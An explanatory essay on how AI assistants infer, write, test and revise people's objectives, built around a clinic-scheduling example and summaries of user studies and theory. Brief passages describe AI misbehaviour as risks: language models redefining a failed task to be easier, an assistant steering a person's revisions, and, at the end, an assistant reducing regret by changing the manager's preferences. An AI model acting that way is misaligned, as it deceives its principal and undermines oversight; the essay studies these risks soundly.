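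1. The user clicks a button, and Poppins captures the visible page and its text.
2. A model that accepts both images and text infers what the user is trying to do. Its instructions tell it to consider the type of task, how far along the work is and who the audience might be.
3. The model writes several candidate objectives, each with a name, a description of one or two sentences and an importance weight from 1 to 10. Poppins selects the one with the highest weight.
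4. Poppins adds this objective to the instructions for generating suggestions, and then to the instructions for a second model that scores them.
5. The user can select a different objective, rewrite the current one, add a new one or delete any of them, then generate new suggestions.

In one example, Poppins infers two objectives for a user drafting a research paper, "Enhance technical clarity" with a weight of 9 and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" with a weight of 8, and goes ahead with the first. Poppins uses the weights to choose one objective, not to trade several off against each other. If it gave "shorten waits" a 9 and "keep patients with their own doctor" an 8, it would pursue short waits alone, repeating the fault in the manager's original instruction.

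The researchers tested the objectives on screens from people's own work. Participants rated each objective's accuracy and usefulness from −3 to 3. They also compared suggestions the model generated with an objective to suggestions it generated from the same screen without one.

| Measure | 14 people, 70 screens | 205 people, 410 screens |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Average usefulness | 2.18 | 2.06 |
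| Preferred the simulated experts | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred the designs for software tools | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Preferred the feedback | 71.4% | 66.1% |

An objective can be accurate without being the person's main one. In the larger study, participants chose their most important goal from the system's top three, shown in random order, or wrote their own. They chose the goal with the highest weight in 42.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three. If the system had used its highest-weighted goal without asking, it would have pursued a less important goal more than half the time. Participants wrote their own goal in only about 2 per cent of cases, but writing a goal takes more effort than picking one. The researchers then generated suggestions from the goal each participant had chosen, so the preference rates in this study partly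 reflect the participants' own choices.

In a third study, 17 people used Poppins and an ordinary chat tool on their own writing. They rated the version with simulated experts at 2.0 and the chat tool at 1.41 for overall quality, again on a scale from −3 to 3. With so few people, this difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, and the differences in usefulness, relevance and control were not significant.

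About 71 per cent of the participants felt they had enough control over the expert version, compared with 53 per cent for chat, but they often hesitated to use it. Some hovered over a setting or said aloud what they wanted to change, then left it alone. Editing took several clicks, and generating a new tool could take minutes. Participants also tended to confirm an inferred goal quickly unless it was noticeably wrong, so an unedited objective is weak evidence that the person agrees with it.

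### A conversation that serves as the reward function

In Blair, Larson and Law's method, a person and a language model discuss what a value such as respect means to the person, and a language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour. In their first study, 21 people watched an agent pick apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully.

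The system groups clips of the agent by similarity and shows the person one typical clip from each group. The person explains whether the agent was respectful, and the model generates a guess about what the judgement depends on, along with other possibilities. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, the guess is that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The model then lists picking up rubbish and stealing apples as other things that might matter. The person can accept or reject these ideas and reconsider the first clips.

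Next, the system looks for the clip it is least sure about, using

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to that label. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The person explains the most uncertain clip, and the explanation joins the conversation. The finished reward function gives each new clip the more probable label. It can separate respectful from disrespectful behaviour, but it can't rank two respectful clips.

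In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals. In both studies, Blair and colleagues tested the methods on cases they had not used to build the reward functions.

| Measure | Respect, 21 people | Car dilemmas, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explained examples but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
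| Accuracy of a small neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of one small network for everyone | 48% | 77% |
| Agreement on labels (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.336 | 0.460 |
| Overlap in the features people used (Jaccard) | 0.357 | 0.464 |

The accuracy figures for respect average the results for respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Jaccard figure is the number of features two people both use divided by the number that either of them uses, averaged over all pairs.

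People had very different ideas of respect. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in participants' explanations. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair used exactly the same set, which helps explain why a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing.

The reflective conversation improved accuracy in both studies, but the neural networks did much better on the car dilemmas. The networks learned from 30 labelled cases per person. The conversation used only six, but it didn't take less of a person's time. Participants spent 18 minutes on average in the conversation about cars and 12 minutes labelling 50 cases, so 30 labels would take about seven minutes. They had already practised by the time they labelled, which may have made them faster.

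The participants also labelled the test cases after the conversation, and several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The conversation may therefore have improved the system's predictions partly by changing the judgements it had to predict. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer model might apply the same conversation more accurately. The person would still find it hard to check the objective by reading the conversation, because the text doesn't show how the model will weigh one remark against another.

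### Turning words into rankings and weights

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a language model can choose for someone who has described what they want. The model chose from two sets of flights, a set of headphones and a set of 4,938 possible exam schedules for a university. For each set, an experienced person described their priorities in writing and ranked a small number of the most relevant options.

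In one method, the model proposes weights, is shown the full details of the option those weights select, and then revises the weights. In the other, a tournament, the model picks one option from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners. Both methods generally did at least as well as simpler ones, such as weighting all the numerical attributes equally or asking the model to rank everything at once. The tournament was more reliable across the different choices, but it produces no weights for the person to inspect.

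The weights method did poorly with strict requirements. The headphone buyer had a firm budget and insisted on certain features. When the researchers removed these requirements, the weights method did much better and the tournament did about as well as before.

Jovine and colleagues also generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top option was one the buyer had ranked. This share was 5.5 per cent with the strict requirements and 24.4 per cent without them. For the exam schedules it was only 0.15 per cent. A low share suggests that few sets of weights would work, but it doesn't prove that no sensible set would, because many of the random sets were absurd, such as those that favoured a higher price.

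People had trouble with the descriptions too. Four other people read them and searched through the options, and many of their top choices were not among those the description's writer had ranked. Four readers are too few to measure the problem, but the result suggests the descriptions left out some of what their writers wanted.

*CritLens*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lets people directly adjust the weights of the criteria they use to choose products or hotels from customer reviews. A language model drafts a tree of criteria and compares them in pairs, estimating for instance that one is three times as important as another. The program then calculates the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, an established method for decisions with several criteria.

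The method requires the comparisons to be consistent. If waiting is three times as important as continuity, and continuity is twice as important as overtime, waiting should be six times as important as overtime. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate 117 tables of comparisons for 20 decisions in fields such as travel, health and finance. Only 67 of them (57.3 per cent) met the method's consistency requirement. After an automatic repair, which searches for consistent values close to the originals, all 117 met it. But consistent weights can still be wrong. A repaired table could make waiting six times as important as overtime when the manager thinks they matter equally.

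The program also shows which reviews the criteria don't cover. A procurement executive choosing printers began with criteria that covered 59.1 per cent of the review excerpts. The executive found complaints about clogged printheads among the rest and added a criterion for printhead reliability, which moved the second-placed printer into first place. After 13 rounds of changes, coverage had reached 68.3 per cent and the top three printers had stopped changing.

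In another case, a management professor choosing hotels for a business trip deleted four criteria, including meeting facilities, because no reviews mentioned them. Deleting criteria for that reason is riskier, since a traveller may need a meeting room even if no reviewer wrote about one.

Eight students tried the program and gave high ratings to adjusting the weights and tracing scores back to reviews, with averages up to 4.75 out of 5. However, the printers' scores are less informative than they look, because a printer's score for printhead reliability is the average overall star rating of reviews that discuss printheads. A printer that clogs can therefore score well if reviewers liked everything else about it.

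### Rules that the person can read and keep

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) writes the objective as a short numbered list. Its system, CLIPR, looks at example tasks, asks the user about preferences the tasks leave open, and condenses the answers into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

In tests with simulated users on three sets of household tasks, CLIPR chose the preferred option in 83.3, 47.8 and 67.1 per cent of cases. GATE, which keeps the interview as a transcript, did so in 64.0, 33.8 and 60.3 per cent. The researchers had written the simulated users' preferences themselves. Rules written by one language model often worked about as well when another model used them, so a person could keep her rules when she changed assistants.

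CLIPR can ask the user another question and draft new rules if its accuracy drops unusually far. It adopts the new rules only if they match recent decisions at least as well as the old rules did. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

The check assumes that the user's preferences are stable. If the clinic manager had approved plan A every month and then decided that continuity mattered, a rule favouring plan B would match fewer of her past decisions, so CLIPR would reject it even though it reflected what she now wanted.

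Hyk and Saisubramanian also had 30 people use the system for choices in a kitchen. CLIPR was right in 84.0 per cent of familiar cases and GATE in 69.5 per cent. For new kinds of case the two were close, at 87.3 and 85.3 per cent. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences, although the rules led to the wrong choice in about one in six familiar cases. The study used a fixed preference profile for all the methods, which made the comparison fairer but the accuracy figures less informative about each participant's own wishes.

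### Recording where each goal came from

Molinaro and colleagues propose a lasting record of a person's goals that would show why each goal is there and who proposed it, which a list of rules usually doesn't. Each goal would link to the broader goals it serves and to the steps that achieve it. The record would also include the outcome, who is responsible, who else is involved, and when and where the work should happen. It would mark which goals the person had stated or endorsed and which the system had only inferred, and keep a history of changes.

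Because the clinic's record links continuity to "fewer medical mistakes", the assistant would have reason to ask the manager about continuity again if the clinic introduced shared patient records. If the assistant noticed her cutting overtime, it could add "reduce overtime" as an inferred goal, provisional until she confirmed it.

Molinaro and colleagues propose this but report no test of it. The links would show how goals relate, but not how many days of waiting a point of continuity is worth. Molinaro and colleagues also warn that an AI system can have an accurate record and still fail to act on it, that approving every update could become a burden, and that employers could use the record to monitor staff.

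The mark for endorsed goals could also mislead. Poppins users confirmed inferred goals quickly, so it would help to distinguish a goal the manager wrote from one she only clicked to accept.

### Testing the written objective on new cases

There is little evidence that edits have the effect people want. Wu and colleagues' program recalculates the ranking when someone changes a weight, and Molinaro and colleagues mention IntentFlow, a system that connects a user's instructions to the outcomes they will produce. Both let people see that an edit had an effect, but people still have to judge whether the result is better. The same is true of a social media feed that lets users rewrite its ranking goal in words. If a user asks for less hostile political content, a fair test would be whether she rates the new selection of posts higher than the old one without knowing which is which.

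The manager could test a whole objective by judging a set of timetables, having the assistant write the objective from only some of her judgements, and seeing how well it predicts the rest. The remaining timetables must include some on which rival objectives disagree. The three sets of weights all put plan B first, so plans A, B and C alone couldn't separate them, but adding plan D would show that at least one set is wrong.

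The assistant also needs enough cases. If the objective matches 14 of 20 judgements, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 per cent, so it might be no better than guessing between two options. The manager should judge some timetables twice, because we can't expect an objective to match her judgements more often than she gives the same judgement twice.

Another useful check is to have a colleague or language model that hasn't seen the conversation predict the manager's choices from the written objective. If the assistant predicts those choices well but the new reader doesn't, the assistant is probably relying on something that isn't in the text, and editing the text might change very little. For instance, the manager could delete the line about overtime, and the assistant might still avoid overtime because it has her earlier complaints about it.

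## Testing a draft objective and revising it

A draft objective can match the manager's judgement of every timetable she has seen and still fail once a scheduler uses it, because the scheduler searches for the timetable that scores highest, which may be one that nobody had thought to show her. Before anyone adopts the draft, the assistant should therefore optimise it in a simulation and show her the highest-scoring timetable.

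### What a wider search finds

So far the scheduler has chosen only among plans A, B and C. Plan D was a test question, and the clinic can't run it. Suppose the clinic now lets the scheduler move patients between doctors and extend opening hours, and the scheduler finds two new plans, E and F.

| Plan | Days' wait | Continuity | Overtime hours | Score: waiting only | Score: waiting and continuity | Score: all three features |
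|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 10 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 70% | 6 | −6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 9 | 85% | 2 | −9 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| E | 2 | 5% | 30 | −2 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| F | 3 | 80% | 60 | −3 | 5 | −7 |

The right-hand column uses the weights the manager would endorse on reflection. Told to "minimise waiting", the scheduler now picks plan E, in which patients wait only two days but hardly ever see their own doctor, and the staff work 30 hours of overtime. By her weights, E is worth −7.5. When the scheduler had only three plans, it followed the same instruction by picking A, worth −2. The instruction and her preferences haven't changed, but the regret has risen from 1.8 to 7.3.

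She might respond by adding continuity at 0.1 per point. This repair works on the original three plans, where it picks B. But among all five it picks F, which has 80 per cent continuity but takes 60 hours of overtime and is worth −7. If she had tested the repair only on the old plans, she would have approved an objective almost as harmful as the one it replaced. Adding overtime as well makes B the winner again, at −0.2. Each repair needs its own test because it changes which plans score well, and the new winner can be bad in a way that the old one wasn't.

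Counting the wrong thing can also do great damage, even at a small weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final goal. The intermediate goal is useful only as a step towards the final one. The final goal gives a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. If the proxy objective gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there. Similarly, an assistant that added a small bonus for each new appointment slot, because slots shorten waits, might get a timetable full of slots that patients can't use.

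### Why omitted features fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that incomplete objectives lead to this kind of loss under fairly general conditions. In their model, a state of the world *s* is a list of *L* attributes, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each one. In the clinic, the attributes could be quick access, continuity and the staff's free time. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower limit.

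The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that counts only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot moves only through feasible states, increasing the proxy's value step by step until it reaches the highest possible value or gets as close as it can.

The first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. The proof assumes that one omitted attribute is still above its limit in the final state. The robot could then lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the final one. The proxy doesn't have to penalize an omitted attribute for this to happen. If it leaves out the staff's free time, the robot can use up that time without lowering the proxy.

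The second theorem states when reaching the lower limit, which might be harmless, does harm. It requires that for every level of utility *u*, however low, the states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for each *u* there is a limit so low that, if an omitted attribute can fall that far, optimising the proxy will eventually take the person below *u*, whichever attributes the proxy counts. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

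Diminishing returns make the condition likely to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute *i* as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much utility the person gains per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, given some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C. Early on, it may be worth moving resources from the omitted attributes to the counted ones. Later, each further gain is smaller and each further loss hurts more.

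The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. Utility ends up negative whichever two attributes the proxy includes. A short trial of a draft objective could therefore end before utility falls, when the draft still looks like an improvement.

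The clinic fits the model only roughly. Continuity can't fall below 0 per cent, so a scheduler that ignores it can lower the manager's score on that feature by at most 7 points compared with plan B. Overtime can rise further, and 60 hours of it takes off 12 points. The theorem also doesn't predict how far a real scheduler will get before it stops finding improvements or runs out of time. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, described the results as interesting but recorded a concern about how well they apply to current real-world settings. The results are a good reason to test every draft, but they don't predict what a particular draft will do.

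### Why repeated updates help

One remedy in the model is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is suitably defined, any gain in it is then an equal gain for the person. The manager could tell the scheduler to shorten waits without changing continuity or overtime. She wouldn't have to choose weights for them, but she would still have to know which attributes to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

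Another remedy is to let the person review the state at regular intervals and replace the proxy or switch the robot off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because before the first one the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. In the worst case, the safest choice is therefore to switch it off at once. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it uses everything it takes from omitted attributes to increase the counted ones.

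With an efficient robot, the person should build the proxy from the *J* attributes that are most sensitive in the current state. Near that state, any increase in the proxy then also increases the person's true utility. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay in that region between reviews, the person can keep improving the outcome by choosing a new proxy at each review. This improvement is guaranteed only until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive. The two remedies can also be combined. If the proxy counts the most and least sensitive attributes at each review, and the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best achievable state.

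The manager could apply this by letting the scheduler shorten the wait by no more than one day between reviews. Cutting the first day might take a little reorganisation, while cutting the fourth might take 15 hours of overtime. She would notice the overtime rising and add it to the objective well before it reached 30 hours.

The guarantees assume that she sees the whole state at each review and knows which attributes matter most to her at that point. This is a demanding assumption, because people in the objective-listing studies left out about half of what mattered to them. If her monthly report contains only features already in the objective, the reviews will never reveal the others. The report should also include things the objective leaves out, such as complaints and staff sickness.

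### How experts revise without help

People who design reward functions mostly revise them by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gathered accounts of the design process behind eight publications on self-driving vehicles, and all eight had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

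Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience or training in the field design a reward function for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents to see what happened.

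Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions in the one-hour session. Of the final reward functions, 83 per cent encoded the task correctly when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. The program moved the food and water at random each time someone trained an agent, so a participant who trained only a few may have seen only easy layouts. This supports the premise of inverse reward design, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

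Most participants (83 per cent) set each state's reward by how good the state was in itself. This plausible method was the main cause of failure. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Because the agent collects a reward at every step, its best strategy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink, earning 0.3 again and again and never eating. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

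Further revision didn't always help. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions under different settings of a learning algorithm and found that the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A good test result may therefore apply only to the program that produced it, and the manager would need to retest her objective if the clinic bought a new scheduler.

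The study covered a single game, and most of its participants were students. It also had a known measure of success. The manager has no such measure, so she has to recognise a bad plan by looking at it.

Better test cases can make bad behaviour easier to find. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that chooses the driving situations in which to test a reward function. In tests with a simulated designer, the situations it chose led to better reward functions than situations picked at random or rated difficult by a rule of thumb. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed. Similarly, a quiet week in August might reveal a flaw that doesn't appear in busy weeks, though the manager may assume that flu season is the hardest test.

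### Scoring a draft against a person's rankings

Optimising every draft can be slow, so a quick check between full tests is useful. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how closely a reward function agrees with a person's rankings. A trajectory is a record of everything an agent did and what happened. The person says which of two trajectories is better, or that they are equal, for a number of pairs. The reward function then scores the same pairs, and the coefficient is

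TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Here *P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X₀* is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and *Y₀* is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Calculating the coefficient doesn't require knowing the true reward function. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories have the same starting conditions and the task has no fixed end. This is useful because neither change affects which behaviour is best.

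The clinic's plans can serve as the trajectories. Suppose the manager ranks them B, C, A, F, E, as her fuller objective would, while "minimise waiting" ranks them E, F, A, B, C. Five plans make ten pairs. Both rankings put B above C, but they order the other nine pairs differently, so the coefficient is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8.

| Features the draft counts | Pairs in her order | TAC | Plan it picks | Regret |
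|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1 of 10 | −0.8 | E | 7.3 |
| Waiting and continuity | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | F | 6.8 |
| Waiting and overtime | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | A | 1.8 |
| All three | 10 of 10 | 1 | B | 0 |

If she thought E and F were equally unacceptable, the draft with waiting and continuity would agree with her on five pairs and disagree on four. The remaining pair, E and F, would be tied in her ranking but not in the draft's. The coefficient would then be 1 / √(9 × 10), or about 0.11.

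Two of the drafts have the same coefficient, but one has almost four times the regret of the other. The coefficient weights every pair equally, whereas the scheduler uses only the top-ranked plan. The mismatch between coefficient and regret can be much larger when there are more plans. Suppose she ranks 20 plans, and a draft keeps her order except that it moves her least favourite to first place. It orders 171 of the 190 pairs as she does, so its coefficient is 0.8, but the scheduler would pick her least favourite plan. She can use the coefficient to compare drafts, but she also needs to check which plan each one ranks first.

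Individual disagreements can be more informative than their total. Plan E has a shorter wait and less overtime than plan F, so a draft that penalises only waiting and overtime will rank E above F however the two are weighted. The manager prefers F because patients see their own doctor. When someone consistently prefers an option that is worse on everything the draft includes, the draft is probably missing a feature.

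The 2025 paper also gives an example with uncertain outcomes. A reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 points for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A journey with a one in ten chance of a crash scores 4 points on average, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who disagreed with that ranking could learn from this one comparison that the penalty was too small. The penalty would have to be more than 90 points for the function to rank staying parked higher.

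Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between ready-made reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. With the coefficient, they chose a reward function that produced good behaviour 41 per cent more often and reported a mental workload 1.5 times lower, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it. However, choosing between finished reward functions is much easier than writing one.

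In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags, and its reward function has eight features. One researcher acted as the expert whose preferences the weights should match, and chose the better video clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with each clip's total reward every time they changed the weights. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

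The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and tested them in 125 landings. On average, the craft reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the other group. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30 per cent lower workload.

Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The reported average and standard error for the second group suggest that one participant's reward function produced nearly all the group's successful landings, while the other four functions almost always failed. Replacing one or two participants could have changed the result a great deal. The work was also laborious, as participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

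Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight features were enough to describe the expert's aims. Their study is encouraging evidence that feedback helps people set the weights of known features, but it didn't test whether people would notice a missing feature.

### Standards that change during testing

The coefficient compares a changing draft with fixed rankings, but testing can change the rankings too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a test of EvalGen, a tool for people who check the output of language models. EvalGen uses a language model to suggest criteria, which the user can edit. While the tool writes several automatic checks for each criterion, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match those marks.

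Nine professionals who used language models at work tried it, mostly on a task in which a model extracted the names of entities from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

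Two participants at first rejected any output in which the extracted entities were not all proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the strict rule was never important, or they may equally have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as adapting their criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which leaves both explanations open.

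One of the two participants with the proper-noun criterion said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. The manager could do the same if she rejected several plans for having too much overtime and then decided that a few extra hours were acceptable. Her marks would look stable even though her standard had changed. When she changes a criterion, the assistant should let her judge the earlier cases again and then test the draft on new ones. Otherwise, her agreement with the draft might rise only because her standard has moved towards it.

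The study had only nine people and one main task, so it shows that criteria can change in this way, but not how often they do or whether the later criteria are better. It is still evidence against a common plan for building an objective, which is to settle all the criteria before looking at any results.

*Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* proposes a framework, HAI-Co², that is designed for such changes. The person and the AI agent build the objective together while they work on the solution. The approach draws on multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research which assumes that people don't have complete preferences before they start analysing a decision.

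The paper sets out a framework and research problems, but doesn't show that people end up with better objectives this way. If the manager and the assistant can change both the plan and the goal, they can also avoid a hard problem by weakening the goal. The paper cites a report from the AI company Anthropic of language models that failed at a task and then redefined it to be easier. The manager could keep a copy of the original objective and a few test cases that neither she nor the assistant changes during the work. Checking a new draft against these will show whether it does well only by its own standard. An assistant might also steer her revisions on purpose, which requires other safeguards.

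### When a person's answers conflict

Some revisions begin with a conflict between a person's own answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. One typical rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had said they wanted to follow, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule.

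This suggests that many inconsistent choices are mistakes by the person's own standard. But people may take an invitation to reconsider as a sign that something is wrong, and some may change an answer because they think the questioner expects it. The experiment also concerned abstract rules and lotteries, while the manager's conflicts will mostly be about how much one feature is worth compared with another.

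In the earlier case, her choices implied a weight of 0.1 per point of continuity, which makes plan B the best, but her answer to a direct question implied 0.16, which makes plan C the best. If the assistant tells her that her answer doesn't fit her choices, she may correct the answer, but she may correct the choices if it describes the mismatch the other way around. Either correction makes her consistent, but the clinic gets plan B if she corrects the answer and plan C if she corrects the choices.

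She may also be right to change nothing. If she has only a rough idea of what continuity is worth, both numbers could be honest estimates, and the assistant should work with the range between them. The rule could also be too simple. The diner who takes the second-largest slice of cake to be polite breaks a rule of consistent choice without making a mistake.

A revision is more likely to correct an error if she can point to something she misread or didn't know. For example, she might say she took "ten more points of continuity" to mean ten more patients, which explains why the old answer was wrong without mentioning the assistant's prompt. If she says only that she wants to be consistent, that is weaker evidence that the revision corrects an error.

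The assistant can also check whether the revision lasts by giving her similar comparisons a week later, in a different order and without reminding her of her earlier answers. If she returns to the old weight, the first revision was probably a reaction to the prompt. To test whether the wording matters, researchers could tell half of a group of managers that their answers conflict with their choices, and the other half that their choices conflict with their answers. If the two halves settle on similar weights, the revisions probably reflect the managers' own preferences. If each half changes whichever one the message presented as the problem, the answers or the choices, the revisions were a result of the wording.

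To measure how often people revise when nothing is wrong, the assistant could also sometimes ask the manager whether she wants to reconsider a pair of answers that already agree. If she changes those as often as the conflicting ones, she is mostly responding to being asked.

### A procedure for revising an objective

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) recommends exploring alternative goals separately from a system's current goal. In its "branch and compare goals" pattern, people simulate the consequences of several goals, compare them, and record their reasons for any change. The system adopts a new goal only after those with authority approve it. In one example, a community compares the results of favouring energy output with those of favouring land preservation before deciding whether to revise its investment goal.

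Zhu and colleagues examined their approach through hypothetical cases and didn't test it on people. Some existing software does part of the job. Google's What-If Tool, for instance, lets users change how costly they consider two kinds of classification error and see how the results change. Together with the evidence on trial and error and changing standards, the pattern suggests the following procedure for the clinic:

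1. Preview the consequences. The assistant optimises the draft in a simulation and shows the manager the winning plan, including figures that the draft doesn't count. For "minimise waiting", she sees 5 per cent continuity and 30 hours of overtime next to the two-day wait.
2. Compare rival objectives side by side. She sees the winners under several drafts, such as plans E, F, A and B, before she sees the weights that produced them. She can reject them all.
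3. Change one thing. She adds a feature, removes one or adjusts a single weight, so that she can tell what caused any difference in the result.
4. Retest. The assistant runs the whole search again, because the winner may be a plan that no earlier draft would have found. It also keeps E and F as permanent test cases and checks that each new draft ranks them below B.
5. Record why. The entry gives the change, the plan that prompted it, who proposed it and what the retest found.

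Making one change at a time can make a feature look less useful than it is. Adding overtime to "minimise waiting" improves the result by 5.5 points, while adding continuity improves it by only 0.5. The manager might conclude that continuity was hardly worth including, though she needs both features to get plan B. A disappointing test is therefore a reason to check what is wrong with the new winning plan before undoing the change. Here she would see the 60 hours of overtime and know what to try next. The clinic should also keep its current timetable until the revised objective has passed its tests, since the intermediate draft would have given it plan F.

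The comparison itself can influence her. Zhu and colleagues warn that which alternatives people are shown, and how, can restrict what they consider, and recommend describing the alternatives in contrasting ways. The assistant could describe plan B once as adding two days to plan A's wait and once as letting patients see their own doctor at 30 per cent more of the visits. If her preference changes with the description, she isn't ready to adopt either objective.

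The procedure also takes time. Zhu and colleagues accept that asking people directly is simpler when their goals are stable and well understood, and that immediate changes may suit small, reversible choices. Moving one clinic session from Tuesday to Wednesday doesn't need all five steps, but changing the objective that produces every timetable for the next year probably does.

A useful entry in the record might read: "We added a penalty of 0.2 per overtime hour, as the manager proposed, because the previous draft chose a plan with 60 overtime hours. The retest chose plan B." If the clinic later hires two more doctors and overtime almost disappears, anyone who wants to delete the penalty can see from the entry that the scheduler might then bring the overtime back.

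## Telling help from influence

An assistant can make the manager more satisfied by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants. Suppose the clinic can run only plans A, B and C and is currently running A. By her fuller objective, A is the worst of the three, with a regret of 1.8. The assistant could remove that regret by moving the clinic to plan B. It could also leave the timetable alone and lead her to value continuity at only 0.02 per percentage point and overtime at 0. The scores would then be:

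- A: −4 + (0.02 × 40) = −3.2
- B: −6 + (0.02 × 70) = −4.6
- C: −9 + (0.02 × 85) = −7.3

Plan A is now the best and her regret is zero, although the patients' and doctors' timetable hasn't changed. If she rated the assistant by how well the timetable suits her, it would do equally well by changing the timetable or changing her mind, and changing her mind might take less work.

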